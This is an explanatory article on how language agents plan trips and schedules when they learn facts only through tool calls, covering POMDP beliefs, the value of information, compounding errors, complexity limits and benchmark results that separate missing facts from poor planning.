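# Can language agents be trusted to plan when they see the world only through tools?

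## What does it mean to plan with tools that show only part of the world?

A language agent is a large language model that chooses an action, receives the result, and repeats this until it delivers an answer. Many of its actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software such as a flight search. An agent planning a trip begins with almost none of the facts it needs, and each search returns a few of them. The quality of the plan depends on which facts the agent finds and how it uses them.

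Most of what follows uses one small example, in which a traveller in Hamburg wants to spend Saturday to Monday in Vienna for no more than €600. The traveller also wants to leave after nine in the morning, have a private room and visit a particular art museum. The agent can search flights, hotels and attractions, and must deliver an itinerary with prices.

### The agent loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its usual form by having a language model write "thoughts" between its actions. It expands the agent's set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. A thought is an action in L. It adds to the text the model reads at the next step but doesn't affect the outside world, so no observation comes back. On the Vienna trip, the agent might start a turn of the loop by writing that museums often close one day a week. It then uses the attraction search to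 look up the museum's opening hours and finds that it closes on Mondays. In its next thought, the agent schedules the visit for Sunday.

In one test, giving a language model a search tool eliminated failures from invented facts in the sample examined, but other kinds of failure remained or appeared. Yao and colleagues tested PaLM-540B, a Google model, on questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and labelled a sample of its failures by hand. When the model reasoned from memory alone, 56% of the failures came from invented facts or reasoning. When it could search Wikipedia, none did, but 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful and another 47% were reasoning errors, which included repeating the same steps. Over the whole test, the model scored slightly lower with search (27.4%) than without it (29.4%).

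The mechanics of a tool call are simple. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, a tool definition consists of a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a schema, which lists the arguments and their types. A tool call gives the name of the tool, a value for each argument (Hamburg, Vienna, Saturday's date) and an identifier that ties the later result to the request. The model itself runs nothing. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the exchange goes like this:

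1. The application sends the model the user's request and the list of tools.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls.
3. The application runs them.
4. It sends the results back together with the conversation so far.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model stops asking for tools, usually because it has a final answer.

The model sees a tool's schema and result but not the code that produces the result, so it cannot check whether a hotel search reads live prices or last month's. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes an error flag that the application can set on the result if a search fails, but somebody has to notice the failure first.

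### States, observations and beliefs

The standard mathematical model of this situation, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), is much older than language models. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP has six parts, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the world reached that state.

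| Part | Meaning | On the Vienna trip |
|---|---|---|
| S, states | Every way the world might be | Every combination of fares, free seats, room prices and opening hours |
| A, actions | Everything the agent can do | The three searches with any arguments, and delivering the plan |
| T, transitions | T(s, a, s′): the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | A search changes nothing, though a seat may sell in the meantime |
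| Ω, observations | Everything the agent might receive | Lists of flights, room prices, opening hours, empty lists, error messages |
| O, observation probabilities | O(s′, a, o): the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′ | How likely the hotel search is to return €145 when the room costs €145 |
| R, reward | R(s, a): what the agent gains by taking action a in state s | 1 for delivering a plan that meets every condition, otherwise 0 |

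Ω and O make the environment partially observable, so the agent never sees the full state and must infer it from the results of its actions. Without them, the model would be an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows the state.

What the agent has in place of the state is a belief, a probability for each state it might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that is almost sure it stands in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. To act on the likeliest floor alone would throw away the fact that the robot is lost, and a lost robot may do better to go and read a sign. After action a and observation o, the old belief b becomes a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

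b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state the action could have led to, the factor O weights each state by how well it fits the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to a hotel in Vienna having a room. Because its data are hours old, the hotel search reports a room 95% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there is none. The answer "available" then raises the probability to (0.95 × 0.6) / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.4), or about 0.88. If the search never erred, the probability would rise to 1, and the agent would be uncertain only about what it had not yet asked.

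Many test environments are error-free in this way. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) simulated a shop and an airline whose databases the agent can read or change only through tool calls, each of which runs a deterministic program. They also count the customer as part of the world, so *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) divides the benchmark's hidden state into a snapshot of the database and the customer's identity and wishes, which the customer reveals gradually in conversation. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test on customer records, is similar. The agent sees the dialogue, the tool results and the tool descriptions, but not the records themselves, the user's private instructions or the checks that decide whether it succeeded.

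Kaelbling and colleagues don't separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because most do some of both. An agent that tries and fails to book a seat, for example, learns that the seat is gone. An agent must therefore judge whether one more search is worth doing, which decision theorists study as the "value of information". *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) points out that the usual language agent acts on the text of its past actions and their results, and keeps no table of probabilities to represent its belief. Two transcripts may support the same belief, say because one agent searched hotels first and another searched flights first, and still lead to different actions. The full transcript contains everything needed to work out the belief, so good decisions are possible in principle, but the model has to work it out again at every step.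 When people speak of what a language agent believes, they mean what its text and its choices imply.

### What the plan must satisfy

The Vienna plan must meet ten conditions. The traveller stated four: the budget, the departure after nine, the private room and the museum. Three more depend on facts the agent can learn only by searching: the museum visit can't fall on a Monday, when the museum is closed, the chosen flight must have a free seat, and the hotel must have a room on both nights. The last three are common sense: no two activities can overlap, the traveller must have time to get from each to the next, and the trip must end back in Hamburg.

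Each such condition is a constraint. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,225 trip requests, sorts its constraints in much the same way, into hard constraints (the user's), environment constraints and commonsense constraints. It does not score environment constraints separately because their effects show up in the other scores. When a city has no flights, for example, agents typically invent one or leave a gap in the plan.

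### Hidden facts and hidden tools

An agent can lack information about the world behind its tools and about the tools themselves. TravelPlanner mostly involves the first problem, since the agent must use six search tools to find the right records among nearly four million. An empty result may mean that no flight exists or that the agent's query was wrong. Xie and colleagues describe agents running on GPT-4-Turbo that kept searching with incorrect dates, although the database held only flights for 2022. The tool worked correctly and returned nothing each time, and the agents eventually gave up.

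An agent can be ignorant about its tools in several ways, one of which is not knowing which tools exist. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts 1,665 retail tools behind a retriever, a search engine that returns at most 30 tools at a time, so the agent has to find tools before it can use them to look up facts. This setup resembles OpenAI's advice to developers, which is to start a turn with fewer than 20 tools and let the model search for the rest.

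Tools also don't always do what their descriptions say. In some runs, Liu and colleagues replace a tool the agent needs but leave at least one other way to reach the answer. When the agent then asks for the status of a refund, it may get an explicit error message or the status "tuna", or the retriever may offer a tool that looks up the status of the order instead. The error message makes the failure clear, and "tuna" is an absurd status, but a hotel price of €95 gives no sign that the true price is €145.

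Tools also change over time. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan et al., 2026) runs the same tasks through six successive versions of a large tool collection, in which tools are renamed, split, merged or removed and some descriptions become outdated. In October 2026, the best system in the comparison, Codex-GPT-5.5, retrieved 90.36% of the tools on the most efficient routes, along with about four times as many that it did not need. It completed 42.27% of the tasks.

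Formally, one could include all this in the state and treat a broken tool as one more unknown fact. The distinction still matters, because Kaelbling and colleagues assume a planner with "a complete and correct model" of how the world behaves. An agent that knows how often the hotel search errs can discount its answers, as in the calculation above, but otherwise it has to learn how far to trust the tool from the tool's own output. Some formal accounts of tool use extend the model in this direction. *MCP-Bench* (2025) adds the set of available servers (the programs that host the tools), and Qiao and colleagues let the set of possible actions vary with the version of the collection.

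Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, object that most evaluations assume a "clean interface", with stable rules and dependable tools. They tested five models in a grid game where the agent sees only a small window of the board, some of what it sees is wrong, seeing more of the board uses energy, and both the board and the agent's own abilities change during play. None of the models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, won more than half of its games at any board size. A grid game is very different from a task like arranging travel, and the result combines the effects of several difficulties, but it suggests that scores from clean interfaces overstate the agents' abilities.

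### Three meanings of "reliable"

A tool call is reliable if it is well formed and returns true data. These conditions are separate. OpenAI's strict mode makes every call conform to the tool's schema, but a conforming call can still search for hotels on the wrong Saturday. A plan is reliable, or fully correct, if it satisfies every constraint. An agent is reliable if it delivers a fully correct plan every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the probability that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed.

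The Vienna trip shows how far apart these can be. Suppose the flights cost €230, and food, tickets and local transport cost €150. The hotel search returns an outdated price of €95 a night without flagging an error. The agent adds €190 for two nights and delivers a plan with a total of €570. But the hotel charges €145 a night at the desk, so the trip costs €670. The plan still meets nine of the ten constraints, including a flight that leaves after nine, a private room and a museum visit on Sunday, but the traveller cannot pay for the trip.

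The same plan can fail even when the data is accurate. If the search returns the correct price of €145 a night but the agent forgets to multiply it by two nights, it will report a total of €525 for a trip that still costs €670. A wrong price can also be harmless, since the plan based on the old price would have stayed within a budget of €700.

Benchmarks score plans in two ways. The constraint-level score is the share of individual constraints that plans satisfy. The stricter score is the share of plans that are fully correct, which TravelPlanner reports as the final pass rate and other benchmarks report as case accuracy. A plan that satisfies 90% of its constraints scores 90% on the first measure but counts as a failure on the second. In 2024, GPT-4-Turbo satisfied 63.3% of TravelPlanner's individual commonsense constraints when it had to find its own facts. Only 2.0% of its plans satisfied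 all of them, and 0.6% also satisfied the user's demands.

Newer models have raised both numbers without closing the gap. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on trips planned to the minute and on shopping baskets with coupons and budgets. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting reached a composite score of 85.8% on the trips, while 35.0% of its plans were fully correct. The composite is stricter than a count of satisfied constraints. Half of it comes from eight commonsense categories, each of which scores zero if any check within it fails, and the other half is awarded only if the plan meets all of the user's requests. *HGM-Dual* (2026), a later attempt to improve agents on the same benchmark, keeps both measures and, for shopping, reports both the share of correct products and the share of exactly correct baskets.

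All-or-nothing scoring can be too severe. A TravelPlanner itinerary fails if it sends the traveller to the same restaurant twice, which many travellers would forgive, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people differ about what counts as common sense. All-or-nothing scoring also misses partial progress, which scoring each constraint separately would show. But for budgets, seats and closing days, it matches the traveller's needs better, because a trip that breaks any one of these constraints cannot go ahead as planned.

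The central question is how often agents that call tools reliably also produce fully correct plans, and whether they do so on every run. Small errors may compound from step to step, or slack in the budget may absorb them. Better searching should repair most plans if agents fail mainly because they lack facts. But if they mainly fail to put the facts together correctly, they will still produce plans that exceed the traveller's budget, even with perfect tools.

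## When is a look-up worth making, and how can correct calls still give a bad plan?

Every search takes an agent at least some time and computing power. The value of information is how much learning a fact before making a decision is expected to improve that decision. A look-up is worth making if this value outweighs the resources used.

Ronald Howard worked out how to value information in a 1966 paper, using the example of a construction company bidding for a contract. The lowest bid wins, so the company would like to know its rivals' lowest bid before setting its own. The most it should pay for that knowledge is its expected profit with it, minus its expected profit without it.

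### Pricing one look-up

The same subtraction gives the value of checking whether a museum is open. Suppose it is open with probability 0.7. Plan A includes a visit and is worth 100 if the museum is open and 0 if it is closed. Plan B, a walk through the old town, is worth 60 either way. Without the look-up, the agent should choose A, which is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 on average. With a perfect look-up, it would choose A whenever the museum is open and B whenever it is closed, for an average of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88. The look-up is worth 88 − 70 = 18.

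Now suppose the look-up is right only 80% of the time, whether the museum is open or closed. It returns "open" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and by Bayes' rule the museum is then open with probability 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90. It returns "closed" with probability 0.38, and the probability that the museum is open falls to 0.14 / 0.38, or about 0.37. The agent chooses A after "open" and B after "closed", and can expect 0.56 × 100 + 0.38 × 60 = 78.8. The look-up is now worth 8.8, compared with 18 if it were always right.

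The two plans are equally good when the museum is open with probability 0.6. An answer of "closed" is useful only if it moves the agent's belief from 0.7 to below that point, and for this the look-up must be right more than about 61% of the time. With a less accurate one, the agent should choose A whatever the answer, so the look-up adds nothing. (Below 39% the answers become useful again, but only to an agent that knows to reverse them.)

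These figures are for an agent that knows how accurate the look-up is. An agent that trusts every answer chooses B whenever it reads "closed", even if the look-up is barely more accurate than chance.

| Accuracy of the look-up | Expected value if the agent knows the accuracy | Expected value if it takes every answer at face value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88 | 88 |
| 80% | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| 61% | 70 | 70 |
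| 50% | 70 | 65 |

A look-up that uses no time or other resources never hurts an agent that correctly allows for errors in the result. But an agent that trusts a poor tool too readily can do worse than one with no tool.

A look-up has no value if the answer can't change the agent's choice, even if that answer is sure to be correct. Suppose there is a second museum next door, so that plan A is worth 65 when the first one is closed. Plan A now beats plan B whether the first museum is open or closed, so the agent has no reason to look up the opening hours, even though it is as uncertain about them as before.

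### From museums to tool calls

Researchers now apply this reasoning to language agents. *ToolGate* (2026), which concerns agents that work with images, takes its rule from Howard: an agent should call a tool only when the expected gain in its final performance exceeds the cost. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) gives a formula for a model that can either answer from memory or call a tool first. The model should make the call if and only if

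P(correct | tool) − P(correct | memory) > (λ / R) · (C_tool − C_memory)

R is the reward for a correct answer, C is the time, text or number of calls used, and λ sets how heavily C counts. If R is 100 and a call adds 5 to λC, the call must raise the probability of a correct answer by more than five percentage points to be worth making. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) adds that an agent with a limited budget should use its calls where it expects the largest gains.

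Asking the user a question is also a look-up, and it uses up the user's patience. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had agents weigh the expected gain from a question against that burden in four tasks, including flight booking. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, and its advantage was largest where questions were a heavy burden.

In practice, the agent isn't given the probabilities. They are also hard to measure afterwards because, as *ToolGate* points out, a single run shows what happened with the call or without it, not both. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) gets around this by restarting the environment from a saved point and trying each possible action in turn. But language models behave partly at random, and the paper proves that one trial per action can rank the actions wrongly.

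### When one look-up is not enough

An agent that judges each look-up on its own can miss the value of making several. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the reward door scores +10, and opening the tiger's door scores -100. The agent can also listen, which scores -1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time.

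After the agent has heard the tiger on the left once, opening the right-hand door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. The agent still shouldn't open a door, so the first listen is worthwhile only because a second can follow. If the second agrees, the agent can be about 97% sure, and opening the door has an expected value of about +6.7. Over a long run, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard on one side two more times than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time instead of 85%, the difference has to be five.

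Repeated listening works here because the errors are independent. But a hotel search that reads an outdated database will return the same €95 every time the agent runs it. If the agent treated each result as fresh evidence, it would grow more certain of a wrong price. Checking a different source, such as the hotel itself, would be better.

Planning a whole trip is even harder. Kaelbling and colleagues say it relies on something like a value-of-information calculation, "only more complex", in which the agent weighs what it would learn from an action, what reward it would get and what the action would change.

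### How small errors compound

A low error rate at each step can still ruin most long plans. If a task has N necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all of them right with probability pᴺ. For 20 steps at 95% each, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that at 99% each, the probability drops below one half at 69 steps.

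The same arithmetic applies to constraints. If plans meet each of eight constraints independently 90% of the time, the constraint-level score is 90%, but only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the plans are fully correct. A large gap between the two scores therefore doesn't indicate a problem with the benchmark.

The formula leaves out recovery, which makes it too pessimistic. An agent that searches for the wrong Saturday can notice the date in the results and search again. In a simple model by Wang and colleagues, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never recovers, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step.

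An agent has to notice an error to repair it. Wang and colleagues used Claude, a language model, to read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the evidence. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes, but it suggests that many errors could have been caught.

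The other assumption is that failures are independent. Without it, the share of fully correct plans can be higher or lower. If each of eight constraints fails in 10% of plans, independent failures leave 43% of plans fully correct. That share rises to 90% if the failures always occur in the same plans, and falls to 20% if no two ever occur in the same plan. Failures coincide when they have a common cause, such as a misread request. They spread out when constraints compete, for instance when a cheaper hotel keeps the trip within budget but is too far from the museum.

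Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested the formula on 23,392 runs by ten open models, using tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. As tasks got longer, some weaker models' success rates fell faster than the formula predicts. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If long tasks have four times as many steps, the formula gives 0.758⁴ = 33% for those, but the model completed 22.2%. The success rate of DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models tested, fell more slowly than the formula predicts. It completed 92.9% of the short tasks and 79.8% of the longest, whereas the formula gives 74% for tasks only four times as long as the short ones.

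The steep declines are more likely to occur because long tasks also have harder steps than because errors are correlated, as Khanal and colleagues propose. The share of runs in which GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest, and few errors have had time to accumulate by that stage. Khanal and colleagues reason that a confused agent tends to stay confused. But for a given average accuracy per step, errors that cluster in the same runs leave more of the other runs flawless, so clustering should raise the success rate above pᴺ.

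The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent compounding as a useful baseline, not an established law. It describes runs that tend to either go well or derail badly, and nobody can yet reliably predict which. For the Vienna trip, the 36% and 43% are best read not as forecasts but as a warning that good averages can hide many failed plans.

### Why no planner can always find the best plan

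An ideal planner would consider every search it could make, every answer it might receive and everything it could do next. Kaelbling and colleagues call a complete plan of this kind a policy tree. It specifies a first action, then a further action for each possible observation, and so on. The tiger problem has only three actions and two observations, but it has 27 policy trees with two steps, 2,187 with three and more than 14 million with four. An algorithm can discard most of them because other trees do at least as well in every situation, but Kaelbling and colleagues' 1998 exact method still became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. If each of 20 flights may or may not have a free seat and each of 30 hotels may or may not have a free room, the Vienna trip has 2⁵⁰ states, about a million billion, without counting prices.

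A better algorithm would not remove the difficulty in general. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time if the planner sees the full state. Polynomial time means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But if part of the state is hidden, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. No algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P equals PSPACE, which few theorists expect.

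That result assumes a limited number of steps. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that without a limit, the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case, no matter how long it runs.

Compact descriptions make planning harder. A list of 50 yes-or-no facts about seats and rooms is short, but it covers 2⁵⁰ possible states. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that, for some problems described this compactly, finding the best policy in polynomial time is provably impossible, and the proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about complexity classes.

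Settling for less than the best plan doesn't remove the obstacle either. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* proves that, for several versions of the problem, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a fixed factor, or a fixed amount, of the best. Some of these results assume that certain complexity classes are distinct, as theorists believe they are. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* restricts the search to policies with a short description. This moves the problem from PSPACE to a lower class, NP^PP, but that class still includes all of NP and so contains many problems with no known fast solution.

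These theorems are about the problem itself, so they apply to a classical solver or a travel agency's software as much as to a language model, and they still apply with a larger model or a better search tool. However, they concern the worst case, and many real trips are easy. When searches are quick and accurate, an agent can look up everything that might matter. With 20 flights each way and 30 hotels, a short program can then compare all 12,000 combinations almost instantly, so the theorems don't explain a failure on a trip like that.

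Planning is hardest when look-ups use a lot of resources or are unreliable, and planners then need approximate methods. One that Chattopadhayay and Halder list, QMDP, assumes that the whole state will become visible after the next action. This makes it fast, but it also means that QMDP gives no value to searching for information. For language agents, they propose a separate module that tracks the agent's belief about the state.

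### Why accurate calls do not guarantee a correct plan

Theory predicts that, to plan well, an agent needs accurate calls only for the facts that could change its decision. Errors about other facts do no harm. Even for those that could change the decision, an answer that is right 80% of the time can be worth having, as it was for the museum.

An agent can make only accurate calls and still plan badly, because it may fail to ask the right questions or use the answers well. It can make ten correct calls about flights and hotels and never check whether the museum opens on Mondays, or it can find the right hotel price and forget the second night, as in the Vienna example. In 71 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the earliest fault was in the agent's own goals, plans or evidence, while in only ten it was in the interface to its tools. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found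 that agents reasoning step by step made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered, even in fully structured environments where actions had no random effects.

One can write the argument as a sum. Let F be the event that the agent has true values for all the facts its plan depends on. Then

P(correct plan) = P(F) · P(correct | F) + P(not F) · P(correct | not F)

More accurate calls can raise P(F), but they don't change P(correct | F), the agent's skill at putting known facts together. Suppose two agents each deliver a fully correct plan 55% of the time, and each succeeds by luck in 10% of the cases where it lacks a fact. The first has all its facts 90% of the time and then plans correctly 60% of the time. The second has all its facts only 60% of the time but then plans correctly 85% of the time. If both were given every fact they needed, the first would improve from 55% to 60% and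 the second from 55% to 85%. Their original scores don't show this difference, so an experimenter has to supply the facts and measure what changes.

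## How much of the failure comes from missing facts, and how much from poor planning?

To separate the two causes, an experimenter runs the same agent once with its tools and once in a full-information condition, where it receives the facts at the start. Any failures that remain in the second run come from poor planning.

Many failures have both causes, so the comparison can't divide them neatly into two groups. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It misses a necessary fact in 80 of them, it would plan badly in 70 even with all the facts, the two problems occur independently, and it never succeeds by luck. It then fails 94 tasks: 24 only because a fact is missing, 14 only because of poor planning, and 56 for both reasons. Supplying the facts repairs the 24 and leaves 70 failures. Using a perfect planner instead would repair only 14. Measuring that would require the opposite control, in which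 a perfect planner works with only the facts the agent found.

### TravelPlanner in 2024

Xie and colleagues built a full-information condition into TravelPlanner, which contains requests for trips of three, five or seven days in the United States. Three-day trips have one destination. For longer trips, the user names only a state, and the agent must choose two or three cities in it. The easiest requests come from one person with a budget, and the hardest combine three demands, such as rooms, food and transport. Twenty graduate students wrote valid plans for the requests. The researchers then reset each budget to the cost of its valid plan, because a generous budget would have let too many plans pass.

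The tools search for cities, flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation, and almost all of the records are flights. An agent has 30 steps, and it must copy any information it will use in the plan into a notebook, because the step that writes the plan has access only to the notebook. An agent can therefore find the right flight but leave it out of the plan because it didn't copy it.

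In February 2024, GPT-4-Turbo produced fully correct plans for 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests when it had to search for the facts, and for 4.4% when it was given them. The other four models produced no fully correct plans when they had to search. Gemini Pro did best of the four when given the facts, with 2.1%.

The scores for single constraints show where the facts helped. Each range below covers GPT-4-Turbo's scores on the easy, medium and hard requests.

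| Constraint | Agent searches | Agent receives the facts |
|---|---|---|
| No invented entries | 31.2–37.4% | 71.5–79.3% |
| No missing entries | 52.9–58.0% | 94.5–96.4% |
| Sensible route between cities | 44.5–54.9% | 99.1–99.7% |
| No conflicting means of transport | 70.1–83.1% | 56.5–87.5% |
| Minimum stay at each hotel | 46.2–51.1% | 28.8–37.4% |
| Budget | 4.4–10.1% | 25.1–37.4% |
| Room type | 12.4–13.8% | 45.7–56.7% |
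| Cuisine | 10.8–11.4% | 46.7–57.5% |
| All constraints at once | 0.3–1.1% | 2.2–8.0% |

When GPT-4-Turbo had to search for facts itself, only about a third of its plans contained nothing invented, and just over half were complete. Both scores rose by about 40 points when it was given the facts. The budget score also rose, but most plans still cost too much. The minimum-stay score fell, perhaps because the invented hotels in the earlier plans had no minimum-stay rules to break.

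Xie and colleagues also compared the agent's notebooks with the searches behind the human-written plans. For a seven-day trip, the reference has four flight searches and four driving distances, one of each for every leg. GPT-4-Turbo's notebooks held an average of 0.8 flight searches and 1.2 driving distances. A traveller needs only one or the other for each leg, but the notebooks averaged just two entries in total for four legs. They were more complete for restaurants, attractions and accommodation, with about 2.4 entries of each kind for three cities.

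Notebooks for three-day trips held an average of one transport entry, though each trip had two legs. If each leg needs its own entry, at most half of those notebooks could cover the whole journey, and even a perfect planner would have failed with the rest. So the small gain from supplying the facts doesn't mean that GPT-4-Turbo searched well. On many trips it both missed facts and planned poorly, as in the 56 tasks in the example above.

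GPT-4-Turbo was the only model the researchers classified as making no errors in the arguments of its tool calls, although some of its searches used the wrong year. Invalid actions made up 37.3% of its tool-use errors and repetitive loops another 6.0%. It often repeated an action that the environment had just rejected as invalid.

Agents that were given the facts made different mistakes. Some gave the outward and return flights the same flight number. Others wrote that they needed to keep costs down and then picked expensive options. A simple program that always took the cheapest flight, room and restaurant met all of the user's demands in 31.8% of its plans, compared with 23.1% for GPT-4-Turbo with the facts. However, all of the program's plans broke at least one commonsense rule.

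The full-information condition also removed some of the planning. Xie and colleagues took the destination cities from the human-written plans, so on the 692 longer trips in the test set the agent did not have to choose where to go. Being given cities that connect well is probably one reason the score for sensible routes rose to 99%. Some of the 3.8-point gain therefore comes from this help with planning. The three-day trips would give a cleaner comparison, since the user already names the city, but Xie and colleagues report results by difficulty, not by length.

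### Newer scores on the same trips

Later models that had to look up the facts themselves did better on TravelPlanner than GPT-4-Turbo had done when given them. In *ATLAS* (September 2025), Choi, Yoon and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 in an ordinary ReAct loop with search tools. Gemini produced fully correct plans for 19.5% of the test requests, and Claude for 10.4%. Models still invented some entries, however. *Planner-R1* (2025) shows a plan by GPT-5 that names hotels that don't exist and leaves out meals on the second day.

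Training on the task has helped more than using a newer general model. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (March 2026), Wu, Sun and colleagues report that Kimi-K2.5, a large open-weight model, scored below 15%. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on similar requests, and its score with the same tools rose from 0.1% to 62.8%. Of the trained model's plans, 87.4% passed every commonsense check, including the checks for invented and missing entries, but only 66.5% met all of the user's demands. Part of the gain may come from learning the benchmark's unwritten rules, such as never repeating a restaurant, because the training rewarded plans that obeyed them.

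These scores are all for agents that search. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) reports scores in both conditions for several methods on the 180 validation requests. Its experiments used older models, the newest being DeepSeek-V3.

| Method | Agent searches | Agent receives the facts |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, the usual loop | 1.11% | 6.67% |
| EvoAgent, which generates a group of specialised agents | 4.44% | 43.33% |
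| Behavior Forest, which plans transport, rooms, meals and sights in parallel under a shared budget | 91.67% | 94.44% |

Having the facts raises ReAct's score by 5.6 points, EvoAgent's by 38.9 and Behavior Forest's by 2.8. ReAct gains little because it plans badly even with the facts, whereas EvoAgent plans fairly well once it has them. Choi and colleagues found something similar when they added EvoAgent to Gemini 2.5 Pro with search, and the score on the test set dropped from 19.5% to 15.6%. They attribute the drop to elaborate planning based on poor search results.

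Behavior Forest's 2.8 points amount to five plans out of 180. If the figures are right, a good enough planning method can make missing facts a minor problem on TravelPlanner. But some methods in the "searching" group may not have searched. The group includes LLM-Modulo, which Choi and colleagues list among the methods that assume the facts are already available.

Two other experiments changed the amount of searching directly. In *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, Fang and Ke (2025) prompted agents to gather information before they planned or revised a plan. On TravelPlanner, this raised the share of fully correct plans only from 5.56% to 6.11%, which would be one extra plan on the validation set. The method helped far more when one hidden fact decided the outcome. When Fang and Ke secretly added a constant error to a simulated robot arm's movements,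 the method raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate to 80%, while no other method exceeded 6%.

Choi and colleagues improved the planning first. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the validation set, searching once and then planning produced fully correct plans 20.6% of the time. Letting a second agent check the plan and send it back up to three times raised this to 31.1%, and further checks helped little. They then let the system search again whenever the checker reported that the known options couldn't produce a valid plan. This raised the score to 44.4%, probably because the improved planner could use what the extra searches found.

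### When a person holds the missing facts

Tang, Fan and colleagues (November 2026) ran a full-information comparison in *From Questions to Decisions*, with much newer models and a different source of facts. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 tasks such as routing vans, rostering nurses and scheduling buses. The agent receives a short request and a set of records. It can write the problem as a mathematical model and pass it to Gurobi, a program that computes the best solution.

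The records are incomplete or out of date, but an operator knows the current facts, such as whether a van broke down that morning or a nurse's certificate has lapsed. The agent can ask the operator questions before it submits a plan, and the operator can send up to 15 messages. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent may revise it twice. In the full-information condition, the agent receives every hidden fact at the start and submits one plan.

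One of the tasks is a dial-a-ride problem, in which two vehicles collect passengers from their doors and the agent has to minimise the total distance. According to the records, vehicle 1 can stay out until 11:40, but the operator knows that it must be back by 10:00, that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, and that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so the agent will learn when vehicle 1 has to return if it asks about that, but will learn nothing by asking "any other constraints?"

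Tang and colleagues use the solver to calculate how much each hidden fact matters. They start with the loss of a plan x in a problem θ:

ℓ(x; θ) = 1 if the plan can't be carried out, and otherwise min{1, (f(x; θ) − z(θ)) / |z(θ)|}

Here f is the cost of the plan and z is the cost of the best possible plan. A plan that costs 20% more than the best one has a loss of 0.2. Now let S be the hidden facts the agent already knows, and let h be one that it doesn't. The agent can't tell whether it faces θ(S), the problem without h, or θ(S + h), the problem with it. The value of knowing h is

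Δ(h, S) = minₓ max{ℓ(x; θ(S)), ℓ(x; θ(S + h))}

The formula takes the larger of each plan's two losses and selects the plan for which that loss is smallest. This is the safest plan for an agent that doesn't ask, and its worst-case loss is called the minimax regret. If one plan is best in both problems, the minimax regret is zero and the agent has no reason to ask.

Vehicle 1's early return has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records. The safe choice is to assume that the vehicle must be back by 10:00. The best route with the early return is 35.3% longer than the best route under the records, so an agent that plays safe may drive that much further than necessary. An agent that assumes a deadline of 11:40 may produce a plan that can't be carried out, which has a loss of 1.

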